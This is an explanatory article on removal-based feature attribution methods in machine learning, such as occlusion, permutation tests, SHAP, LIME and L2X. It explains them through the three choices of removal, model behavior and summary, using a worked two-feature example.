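# Feature attribution methods as choices of removal, model behavior and summary

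## Background: asking a model to predict with part of its input missing

Feature attribution methods explain what a trained machine learning model does with its input by giving each part of the input a number for how much it influenced the output. Many of the best-known methods compute these numbers by removing part of the input, running the model again and measuring the change. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 such methods and specifies each by three choices: how to remove features, which behavior of the model to track, and how to summarize the effects. Removing part of the input is harder than it sounds, and two methods that do it differently can explain the same prediction differently.

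### Models, features and scores

A trained model is a function, *f*, that turns an input into a prediction. Training has already set its internal numbers, so analysts who want to explain the model leave *f* unchanged and study its predictions on chosen inputs. Each input has *d* features, x1 to xd. In a table of patients, each column is a feature, such as age, blood pressure or a test result. In a text, the features are usually words. In an image, they can be single pixels, but one pixel rarely matters much, so analysts often divide the image into patches and treat each patch as one feature. The prediction may be a quantity, such as the price of a house, or a probability, such as the chance that a scan shows a tumor.

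*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a list of *d* numbers that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the features. A positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Feature selection methods only name a set of influential features, without scoring them. Both kinds of explanation describe the model, not the world. If a model predicts illness from the make of the scanner, a good attribution gives that feature a high score, even if scanners have little to do with disease.

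Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why a model rejected one person's loan application. A global explanation covers the model's behavior across a whole dataset, and could show a bank which columns its loan model depends on over all its applicants. A column's importance can differ between the two. For example, a column for past bankruptcies might be zero for nearly everyone and hardly affect the model's overall accuracy, but still decide an application where it isn't zero.

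### What stands in for the missing part

In their lecture *Feature importance explanations* (2022), Covert and Lee introduce removal with the example of a doctor reading a scan. If an important part of the scan is covered, the doctor's diagnosis should change. But a doctor knows that the region is covered and can reason from what is left, while most models have no way to represent "covered". A formula with ten inputs has no value when one is missing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) make the same observation about convolutional networks, long the standard type of image model, which slide small filters across the picture and need a picture without holes. Every removal method therefore needs a rule for what to put in the gap.

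Two older methods show how different the rules can be. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square over an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. A patch's score is the prediction for the full image minus the prediction with that patch blanked out.

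The permutation test is even older. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) shuffled one column of a dataset at a time, so that each row received another row's value for that feature, and measured how much the model's error rose. When the model predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues, shuffling one particular vote tripled the error.

Occlusion gives a local explanation and fills the gap with a constant, while the permutation test gives a global one and fills the gap with real values from other rows. Neither method removes the feature from the input. The model still receives a picture with a grey square in it, or a column of plausible votes matched to the wrong people.

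A model can react to the filler that replaces missing input. Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and ran it through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Depending on which patches were black, it labeled the image "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles, "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". They also ran LIME, a popular attribution method that switches regions of an image off and on, with eight filler colors. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for one color overlapped with those for another barely more than randomly chosen regions would have.

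The problem has persisted in newer networks since 2022. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumor changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. A drop in the prediction after a feature is removed therefore mixes the effect of losing the feature's information with the effect of an unusual replacement, and an attribution score alone does not separate the two.

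Some models accept incomplete inputs. A vision transformer handles an image as a collection of patches, so Jain and colleagues could drop the unwanted ones. Most of the bias then disappeared. The improvement came from dropping the patches rather than from using a transformer, since the brain-scan model is also a transformer but had its patches blacked out. With a language model, one can leave a field out of the prompt. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that classify rows of a table, deletes the whole entry "Age: 50", because hiding only the token "5" would leave "Age: 0", which states a false age instead of omitting it. TabPFN, a recent model for tabular data, can handle missing values, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses this ability to predict from part of a row.

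These exceptions make removal more natural where they apply, but an analyst who relies on them is still choosing one way of filling in for the missing part over others. The model's output when a piece is absent depends on how the model was built and on what gaps, if any, its training data contained.

### Why the effects need a summary

Occlusion and the permutation test remove one feature at a time, which can be badly misleading when two features can substitute for each other. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two smoke detectors trips, and both have tripped. Disconnecting either detector alone doesn't stop the alarm, so one-at-a-time removal gives both a score of zero, even though together they caused it. Their effect shows up only when both are disconnected at once.

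Breiman found a milder case in a diabetes dataset. The permutation test ranked variable 2 first by a wide margin, followed by variables 8 and 6, in that order. But when he built models from only a few variables, the order of the last two reversed. Variable 2 alone gave an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered this only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so it adds little once variable 2 is included.

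A full account of a model's dependence on its features would therefore cover every combination of them. Each feature is either present or absent, which makes two possibilities per feature, and the possibilities multiply:

$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2}_{d \text{ times}} = 2^d$$

The count includes the full input and the empty set, in which every feature is missing. Two features give 4 subsets, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, has 196 features and about 10^59 subsets, too many to run through a model. Olsen and Christensen wanted exact scores with no sampling error, so they kept to datasets with few features. Their simulations use eight features, which give 256 subsets.

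Even with more computing power, nobody could take in a table with a million rows. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that a description giving each subset its own contribution is complete but hard to interpret, because it has 2^d coefficients. So some rule has to reduce the table to *d* scores or a short list of features, and this will lose information.

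The person who designs the rule chooses which information it loses. Removing one feature at a time is one such rule. It uses only *d* + 1 rows of the table: the full input and the *d* inputs with one feature missing. Another rule starts from the empty set and adds a single feature. In the smoke detector example, this gives each detector full credit instead of none, because either one alone is enough to set off the alarm. Both results come from the same four-row table, and each is correct for the rows it uses.

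### Conflicting explanations in practice

People who work with attributions regularly run into such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One described a rejected loan for which one explanation counted bankruptcy towards the rejection and another counted it against. The interviewees minded when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but did not much mind differences in the raw numbers, since the methods measure on different scales. In a follow-up survey about how people settle such conflicts, most respondents either described an arbitrary habit, such as trusting a favorite method, or did not know.

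A single attribution method can give conflicting results when only the removal rule changes. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compared several removal rules on a model of house prices, using the same type of score throughout, and found that the scores for a feature such as floor area differed by more than chance. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) tested a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. It varied the size and shape of the hidden patches and what replaced them: a constant, values drawn from the surroundings, a piece of another image, or the same pixels in shuffled order. The maps of important regions changed with these settings and sometimes contradicted each other. A filler value can also have a physical meaning in radar data, so a grey square that is treated as neutral in a photograph may not be neutral there.

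### A model with two features

With real networks it is hard to tell whether a conflict comes from the methods or from some oddity of the network. A model small enough to write on one line avoids that difficulty. Let x1 and x2 be two yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each equals 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of cases. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 8x_1 + 4x_1x_2$$

and there are only four possible inputs:

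| x1 | x2 | Share of cases | Prediction f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 |

The model predicts 12 for the input (1,1). How much of that is due to x1, and how much to x2?

Knowing the full formula does not settle the question. The 8 clearly comes from x1, but the 4 appears only when both features are 1, and the formula does not determine whether it belongs to x1, to x2 or partly to each. When x1 is 0, x2 has no effect on the output. But the two features nearly always match in the data, so someone who knew only that x2 was 1 could be fairly confident that x1 was 1 too, and would expect a high prediction. Reasonable people disagree about whether x2 deserves credit for this indirect evidence about x1.

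*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces conflicts between explanations to these same two sources, features that act jointly and features that depend on each other. In its own toy model with four features, one feature gets either a score of zero or the whole joint term, depending on how the method treats the interaction.

Reputable methods also give different scores for the two-feature model at the single input (1,1). The common ones score x1 higher than x2, but the gap is large in some and small in others, and the sum of the two scores varies too. All of the methods are applied to the same *f* and the same input, and none of them makes an arithmetic error.

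## The removal view: many methods specified by three choices

If none of the methods contains an arithmetic error, their conflicting scores must come from their designers' decisions. In the workshop paper *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee argue that a large class of methods involves three such decisions. They extended the paper to 90 pages, with added theory and experiments, in *Explaining by Removing*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021.

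The lecture *Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) illustrates the idea by comparing the permutation test with occlusion. The two methods follow similar steps, though they look different. Both corrupt the input and score a feature by the change that results when it alone is missing. The permutation test measures the change in the model's accuracy, and occlusion measures the change in a single prediction.

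### Three functions

Covert and colleagues define a removal-based explanation as one that measures the impact of removing groups of features from a model. They express each of the three choices as a mathematical function.

The choice of removal is a subset function, *F*. It takes an input *x* and a subset *S* of the features, and returns a prediction that ignores the values of all the others:

$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever } x_S = x'_S$$

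Here x_S stands for the values of the features in *S*. If *S* contains only age and blood pressure, *F* must give the same prediction for two patients who match on both, whatever else is in their records. *F* usually extends an existing model *f*, in which case *F* must give the same output as *f* when every feature is present.

The choice of model behavior determines a set function, *u*, which gives one number for each subset of features. If the goal is to explain a single prediction, *u*(*S*) is the output of *F* for that input. If the goal is to explain accuracy, *u*(*S*) is the negative of the average loss (a measure of error) over the dataset, so that more informative subsets get higher values. With *d* features, *u* has 2^d values, which is why a summary is necessary.

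The choice of summary is an explanation mapping, *E*. It takes the whole set function and returns *d* scores for feature attribution or a subset of the features for feature selection.

The two-feature model *f* = 8x1 + 4x1x2 shows how the functions work together. If the input is (1,1), *F* replaces missing features with zeros, and *u* is the prediction, then *u* is 12 with both features, 8 with x1 alone, and 0 with x2 alone or neither feature. If *E* removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does, x1 scores 12 − 0 = 12 and x2 scores 12 − 8 = 4.

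We can keep the model, the filler and the four values of *u*, and change only *E*, to the Shapley value, which averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which features can be added. x1 adds 8 when it comes first and 12 when it comes second, so its score is 10. x2 adds 0 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its score is 2.

Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, fit the same template. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature its Shapley value for a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random groups of features and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, giving more weight to samples close to the original input. The simple model's coefficients are the scores.

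| Method | Removal | Model behavior | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| Permutation test | Draw values from other rows | Average loss over the dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| SHAP | Average over likely values, or over values from other rows | One prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME for images | Set to default values, such as gray | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted additive model |

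SHAP has two entries under removal because its definition and its usual implementation differ. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional removal, which averages predictions over values of the removed features that are likely given the features kept. This is hard to compute, so the software uses marginal removal by default, which draws their values without regard to the features kept.

The permutation test fits its row in the table only approximately. In the formula for average loss, *F* averages the predictions over possible replacement values before the loss is computed. Breiman's shuffling gives each data row one replacement value and takes the loss of that single prediction. With squared error, this makes Breiman's loss higher on average by the variance of the predictions across replacements. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that they generalized several methods beyond their original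 descriptions to include them in the class.

### Methods that differ in one choice

Covert and colleagues list the 26 methods in 29 rows because they don't count minor variations as separate methods. Researchers had developed these methods for different purposes: explaining image classifiers, ranking the columns of a dataset, applying game theory, and selecting features. Most of the methods explain single predictions, and the Shapley value is the most common summary.

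Many of them differ from another in a single choice. It takes only three steps to get from occlusion to SAGE, a global method that looks nothing like it:

- Occlusion replaces a patch of an image with a constant. PredDiff also removes one patch at a time and tracks one prediction, but it fills the gap with values inferred from the bordering pixels. Only the removal has changed.
- PredDiff and SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee defined it, both aim at conditional removal and track one prediction. SHAP replaces one-at-a-time removal with the Shapley value, so only the summary has changed.
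- SHAP and SAGE share conditional removal and the Shapley value. SAGE tracks the average loss over a dataset instead of one prediction, so only the model behavior has changed.

The last pair has an exact numerical link. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which introduced SAGE, proved that SAGE scores equal the average of SHAP scores for the loss on individual examples. A relationship like this is hard to spot when each method is described with its own vocabulary and algorithm.

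Breaking methods into choices also makes them easier to repair. Conditional removal spreads credit among correlated features, which some users find unhelpful. An analyst could change the removal rule, but Covert and colleagues point out that changing the summary to a variant of the Shapley value can also help, by concentrating the credit on fewer features. They call the differences between methods "often" minor and interchangeable. Interchangeable seems right, but "minor" understates them, since changing the summary alone halved the score of x2 in the two-feature model.

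The three choices do not always specify a method completely, because they describe what it aims to compute but not how it approximates the result. L2X and REAL-X, for example, make the same three choices but give different explanations. Both select features with the help of a surrogate model, a second model that learns to match the original's predictions when features are hidden. L2X trains its surrogate together with the model that selects the features, so the selection itself can leak information about the answer. REAL-X prevents this by training the surrogate first, on random subsets of features.

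Some methods on the list do not meet the definition of *F*, because the prediction still depends on what was supposedly removed. Two methods remove parts of an image by blurring them, but a blurred mountain is still recognizable. The version of LIME for tables replaces a value with one drawn from a distribution that depends on the original value. Covert and colleagues concede that these methods do not fully remove features.

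The boldest claim of the removal view is that the three choices are independent, so any removal rule can go with any behavior and any summary. The workshop paper calls every empty position in the grid of methods a viable new method. Formally, independence follows almost directly from the definitions, since *E* accepts any set function, however *F* and *u* produced it. Whether all the combinations give useful explanations is an empirical question, tested by the experiments on untried combinations discussed later.

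### Earlier and narrower unifications

Before their work with Covert, Lundberg and Lee had twice described what some of these methods have in common. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) proposed that several methods share an additive form, a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. A year later they named six methods that fit it: LIME, three methods based on Shapley values, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass credit backwards through a neural network. They also proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable. All six methods produce scores for a single prediction, so the class excludes global methods and feature selection.

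Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, studied a different set of methods, which use gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes). They rewrote four of these methods as one backward calculation in which each method has its own rule for nonlinear steps, and proved conditions under which some of them give the same results. They used occlusion, which is not one of the four, mainly as a benchmark.

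In 2019, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues presented a more procedural framework, SIPA, which *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites. It divides methods that treat the model as a black box into four stages: sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. Intervention is close to removal, and aggregation is close to summary. Covert and colleagues do not discuss SIPA when they review earlier unifications, but they claim only to be the first to treat removal, behavior and summary together in one framework.

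The SAGE paper also unified global methods. Covert and colleagues called a method an additive importance measure if the sum of its scores for a set of features approximates the predictive power of that set. They sorted these methods by the subsets for which the approximation is good. For permutation tests, it is good when at most one feature is missing, and for scores based on each feature's own correlation with the outcome, when at most one is present. SAGE takes all subsets into account.

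The removal view covers far more methods than any of these except perhaps SIPA, but it does not include every method they cover. The list of 26 omits two of the six methods in Lundberg and Lee's class, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. That class grouped methods by the form of their explanations, so it could include methods that do not remove features.

### Subtraction in human reasoning

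Many researchers arrived at the same principle while working on different models, often without reference to each other. In the workshop paper, Covert and colleagues only speculated that cognitive psychology might explain why. In the journal paper, they argue that removal is an ordinary way for people to reason about causes.

"Explaining by Removing" traces the removal approach to the method of difference, one of five methods that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed for finding causes. The method compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not. If the two cases differ in only one respect, that difference is the cause or part of it. In the corresponding thought experiment, which psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, someone imagines that an event did not happen and asks whether the outcome would have been the same. Removing a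 feature and running the model again performs this experiment on the model. It tests for causes of the model's output, not of the illness or loan default that the model predicts.

The parallel convincingly explains why removal comes naturally, although it rests on a reading of the literature, not a study of how the 26 methods were developed. It gives less reason to trust the scores. Mill's method needs two cases that differ in only one respect, but covering the dog's face with a grey square both removes the face and adds a square. Removing one cause at a time also fails for the two smoke detectors, because either would have set off the alarm without the other. The Shapley value handles that case by combining many subtractions, but few people reason that way unaided. Covert and colleagues cite a 2020 user study in which people understood SHAP's charts less well than simpler explanations and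 found them more mentally demanding.

### What falls outside the class

The class excludes models simple enough to read directly, such as a short formula, because they need no separate explanation method. It also excludes gradient and propagation methods, including some of the most popular tools for neural networks. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to a feature, not the effect of removing it.

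Removal methods and gradient methods overlap. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion with zeros can be written with gradients, because a feature's score equals its value times the average gradient as that feature alone moves from zero to that value. But some gradient methods require choices that the three functions cannot express. Sarpong and Commey sort local additive methods by five choices, two of which have no counterpart in the removal view. One is the path along which a method moves the input from a reference point to its actual value. The other is the conservation rule that governs how a method passes credit back through a network's layers. Their taxonomy leaves out global methods such as the permutation test.

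The framework's omission of counterfactual examples is less obvious, since the framework itself appeals to counterfactual reasoning. A counterfactual example changes a few features until the decision changes. It might tell a rejected loan applicant that the model would have approved the loan at a somewhat higher income. This replaces feature values with others chosen for their effect, rather than removing features. Covert and colleagues object that it would take many such examples to show how much each feature matters, while a removal-based score summarizes many subtractions in one number. Still, a single example may be more useful to the applicant than a full list of scores, because it shows something the applicant could change.

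## The first choice: how features are removed

A score calculated by subtracting predictions can be no better than those predictions, which come from the subset function *F*. *F* must not depend on the hidden values. This condition is called invariance, and it lets Covert and colleagues shorten *F*(x, S) to *F*(x_S). They call *F* a subset extension of *f* if it also equals *f* when no feature is missing.

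These conditions are weak. A function that returned *f*(x) for complete inputs and 7 for all incomplete ones would satisfy both, but the attribution scores computed from it would be worthless. Invariance prevents the hidden values from affecting the output, but it doesn't specify what the model should predict without them. The 26 methods make this prediction in 14 different ways, which fall into four groups: fixed values, image edits, averages and trained substitutes.

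### Fixed values

The simplest form of baseline removal sets every hidden feature to zero, so that *F*(x_S) = *f*(x_S, 0). RISE works this way. It covers random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average prediction when that pixel is visible. A more general rule gives each feature its own default value *r*:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

The bar over *S* marks the hidden features. LIME for images follows this rule. Either version needs only one run of the model per subset.

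If we remove features by setting them to zero, the two-feature model *f* = 8x1 + 4x1x2 gives these predictions for the input (1,1): 0 when we keep neither feature, 8 when we keep only x1, 0 when we keep only x2, and 12 when we keep both. In this model zero means "no", which is as definite an answer as "yes", yet the rule uses it to represent the absence of information.

The default also limits what an explanation can show. If we fill the gaps with ones instead, hiding features of (1,1) changes nothing. All four subsets give 12, so neither feature gets any credit. Similarly, hiding features of (0,0) changes nothing if we fill the gaps with zeros.

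Filling the gaps with averages gives the model values that no row of the data contains, though it may look like a fairer default. Each feature is a yes or no with a mean of 0.5, so the model receives 0.5 for every removed feature, which gives 5, 10, 6 and 12 for the same four subsets.

### Edited images

Three of the removal rules apply only to images. One of them, from Minimal Image Representation, extends the values of neighboring pixels into the removed region. The method divides the image into segments and removes them one at a time, always choosing the segment whose removal lowers the class probability least, until the model misclassifies the image.

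Meaningful Perturbations blurs the hidden region, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This breaks the invariance condition, because the average includes the hidden pixels themselves. Blurring removes fine texture but leaves large, smooth shapes, so the method will tend to understate the influence of a mountain compared with that of a patch of fur.

FIDO-CA fills the hole with a generative model, a network that produces plausible content to fit the visible part:

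$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, z), \qquad z \text{ drawn once from } G(x_S)$$

A perfect generator *G* would draw from the true distribution of the hidden values given the kept ones. FIDO-CA uses a single draw, so its result depends partly on chance. In the two-feature model, if we know only that x1 = 1, the draw would give x2 = 1 and a prediction of 12 with probability 0.9, and x2 = 0 and a prediction of 8 with probability 0.1.

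### Averages over possible values

Averaging over many draws removes the luck, but then the analyst has to choose a distribution. Four rules have the same form and differ only in that choice:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Uniform:}\quad & F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{\prod_i u_i(X_i)}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]\\
\text{Product of marginals:}\quad & F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{\prod_i p(X_i)}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]\\
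\text{Marginal:}\quad & F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(X_{\bar S})}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]\\
\text{Conditional:}\quad & F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *p* is the distribution of the data, and u_i is the uniform distribution over the range of feature *i*. Covert and colleagues attribute the uniform rule to the 2010 version of IME, an early method based on Shapley values, though they find that version's description ambiguous. For incomes, this rule would draw evenly between the lowest and highest in the data, which gives very high incomes far too much weight.

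Quantitative Input Influence (QII) draws a value for each hidden feature separately from that feature's column in the data. KernelSHAP, the practical version of SHAP, uses marginal removal and takes all the hidden values together from one row. This preserves the relationships among the hidden features but not their relationships with the kept ones. SHAP's original definition uses conditional removal, which preserves both.

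Suppose we know only that x2 = 1. Marginal removal treats x1 as equally likely to be 1 or 0, which gives (12 + 0)/2 = 6. Conditional removal gives 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8, because the features agree in 90% of cases. If we know only that x1 = 1, marginal removal gives (12 + 8)/2 = 10 and conditional removal gives 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8 = 11.6. If we know neither feature, both give the average prediction over the data, 5.8.

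| Removal rule | Keep nothing | Keep x1 | Keep x2 | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Means | 5 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Uniform, or product of marginals | 5 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Marginal | 5.8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Conditional | 5.8 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 12 |

The rules differ most in the value they give x2 on its own, because they fill in x1 differently. Replacement with zeros sets x1 to "no", marginal removal makes both values equally likely, and conditional removal makes x1 likely to match x2. Marginal removal gives the input (0,1) half the weight in its average of 6, although this input makes up only 5% of cases. A model trained on real data may have had few examples from which to learn what to predict there. Conditional removal gives such inputs little weight, but its 10.8 mostly reflects the information x2 carries about x1, since *f* returns 0 whenever x1 is 0.

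QII and KernelSHAP differ in the column for keeping nothing. QII draws x1 and x2 independently, which makes all four inputs equally common, and gets 5. KernelSHAP draws them as a pair and gets 5.8.

The table also shows how far mean replacement can stray from conditional removal. Covert and colleagues, following Lundberg and Lee, connect the two with a pair of approximations:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}])$$

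The first step assumes that the features are independent, so that the kept values carry no information about the hidden ones. The second assumes that the model is linear, so that the prediction for the average input equals the average prediction. Without both assumptions, the first and last quantities may differ. In the two-feature model, the whole gap comes from dependence, because the product term is linear in each feature separately. A threshold would make the second step fail too. Suppose a model outputs 10 if a 0/1 feature exceeds 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the feature is 1 in half the rows, the average prediction is 5, but the prediction at the mean of 0.5 is 0.

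Conditional removal is the hardest of these rules to carry out. With two yes/no features, an analyst can average over the rows where x2 = 1. With twenty kept features, there may be no matching rows, and with continuous measurements there are rarely any. Analysts then use rows with similar values, assume a convenient distribution such as a multivariate Gaussian, or train another model. Covert and colleagues think the effort is worthwhile because they regard conditional removal as the only rule consistent with the data distribution.

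Two more averaging rules do not fit the pattern. LIME for tables replaces a categorical value with one drawn from the feature's other values. For a continuous feature, it divides the range into bins by default and draws a value from a different bin.

The two-feature model shows how a prediction can reveal the value that was hidden. Suppose we keep x1 = 1 and hide x2. For the input (1,1), LIME must change x2 to 0, and the prediction is 8. For the input (1,0), it must change x2 to 1, and the prediction is 12. Invariance requires the same prediction for both inputs, since they agree on everything we kept. Because the predictions differ, anyone who knows the model can work out the original value of x2.

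TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, uses the tree as a rough model of the data. When it reaches a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of the data that went each way. This satisfies invariance, but the result depends on the order of the tree's splits. Suppose a tree for our model splits on x1 first and then on x2. Keeping x1 gives 11.6, the conditional answer, while keeping x2 gives 6, the marginal answer. A tree that computes the same function but splits on x2 first gives 10 for x1 and 10.8 for x2.

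### Trained substitutes

The other three rules on the 2021 list rely on training to produce predictions from partial inputs. A surrogate model receives the kept values, with markers for the missing ones, and learns to reproduce the original model's output:

$$\text{minimize the average of } \big(f(x) - F(x_S)\big)^2 \text{ over inputs } x \text{ and subsets } S$$

Other losses can replace squared error, and training repeatedly draws new subsets *S*. Missing features need their own marker, because a network cannot distinguish "missing" from "no" if zero stands for both. In experiments on census data, Covert and colleagues marked missing values with −1, which never occurred in the data, and also gave the surrogate a list of which features were missing.

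With squared error, the best possible surrogate performs conditional removal exactly. In the training cases where it receives only x2 = 1, the target is 12 in 90% of them and 0 in the rest, so the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 10.8. The surrogate can learn this number without anyone having to model how x1 depends on x2. REAL-X removes features this way, to the extent that its imperfect network can.

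INVASE introduces missing values while training the predictive model itself, so the model learns to predict the true outcome instead of another model's output. The original 2009 version of IME trains a separate model for every subset of features, which means 1,024 models for ten features, and sets *F*(x_S) = f_S(x_S).

Both approaches also agree with conditional removal if training finds the best possible predictor for every subset. Otherwise, they may describe the data instead of the model under study. For example, suppose *f* ignores a useful column because of a bug. A separate model trained on that column alone will still use it, so the explanation will assign importance to a feature that has no effect on *f*.

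### When the choice of subset gives away the answer

The results for surrogates and for training with missing values hold only if training draws the subsets independently of the input. L2X and INVASE violate this condition because a selector network that sees the whole input picks the subsets while the substitute trains. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes the objectives of the two methods as nearly identical.

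Even in the two-feature model, the choice of which feature to keep can leak the answer. Suppose the selector keeps only x2 for the input (1,1) and only x1 for the other three inputs. The substitute can then learn to predict 12 when it receives x2 = 1, 8 when it receives x1 = 1, and 0 when it receives x1 = 0. These predictions are always correct, even though x1 = 1 alone doesn't determine whether the output is 8 or 12, because the selector's choice of feature provides the missing information.

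For the input (1,1), this method selects x2 as the important feature. A surrogate trained on random subsets would predict 11.6 from x1 and 10.8 from x2, so the prediction from x1 is closer to the model's actual output of 12.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed the same failure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They let L2X keep a single pixel per image, and its substitute still identified 96.0% of the digits. They then built EVAL-X, a separate model trained on random subsets, and gave it the same single pixels. EVAL-X identified 11.4%, close to the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The selector had in effect classified the digit and encoded the result in the pixel's position.

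This follows from the training objective. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained method that is penalized for each feature it keeps does best by keeping at most one.

Leakage can also cause an explanation to omit an important feature. In the artificial data of Jethani and colleagues, the sign of one feature, x11, determined which of two formulas produced the label, and each formula used its own group of other features. A jointly trained substitute can infer the sign of x11 from the group that the selector kept, so the selector can leave x11 out. L2X kept x11 in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. Jethani and colleagues suggest a medical parallel in which troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which scan a doctor should rely on. An explanation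 could highlight the scan and omit troponin.

REAL-X fixes this by training its substitute on random subsets that keep each feature with probability one half. The substitute never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code from them. REAL-X kept x11 every time. On MNIST, its accuracy was 93.8% when measured by its own substitute and 86.7% when measured by EVAL-X. The comparison with L2X is uneven because REAL-X could keep many more pixels. The fall in L2X's own accuracy from 96.0% to 11.4% is therefore the stronger evidence.

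The repair had a drawback, since about 11% of the features that REAL-X kept in the first artificial dataset were irrelevant, compared with about 1% for INVASE. Still, when two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, REAL-X received an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

*Hide&Seek* (2026) reports that L2X and INVASE can also leak when the output is a number instead of a class, a case the 2021 proofs don't cover.

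### Worst cases instead of averages

An average of 10.8 hides the case where x2 is 1 and the model outputs 0. Logic-based methods, which are not on the 2021 list, test for such exceptions by checking whether the prediction would hold for *every* value of the removed features.

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, compute such sets for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their procedure starts with every feature fixed at its input value and tries to free one feature at a time. A solver looks for values of the freed features that would change the class. If the solver finds none, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the feature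 goes back into the explanation.

They also compute how weak the prediction can become. For an input in the positive class, this amounts to the removal rule

$$F(x_S) = \min_{z}\, f(x_S, z_{\bar S})$$

and for the negative class the minimum becomes a maximum. Once we fix the direction, *F* depends only on the kept values, so it is a valid subset function.

For the input (1,1) of the two-feature model, the minimum gives 0, 8, 0 and 12, the same as filling with zeros, because a "yes" never lowers this model's output and so zeros give the lowest output. If we call an output of 6 or more "high", x1 = 1 alone guarantees a high output, but x2 = 1 does not. The abductive explanation is therefore x1 by itself, although conditional removal predicted 10.8 from x2 alone.

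A guarantee about the class can cover predictions with very different levels of confidence. In an example from Chagas and colleagues, the same two petal measurements guarantee the predicted species of two irises, but the model is 98% confident about one flower and 51% about the other. In their experiments, requiring a minimum level of confidence made the explanations only modestly longer.

The search is much simpler for a linear model, in which each feature adds its own term to the score. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) starts with the worst possible term for every feature, then replaces it with the actual term for each feature in the explanation. The paper covers models that give no answer when the score falls in a middle range, so the method needs the highest possible score as well as the lowest.

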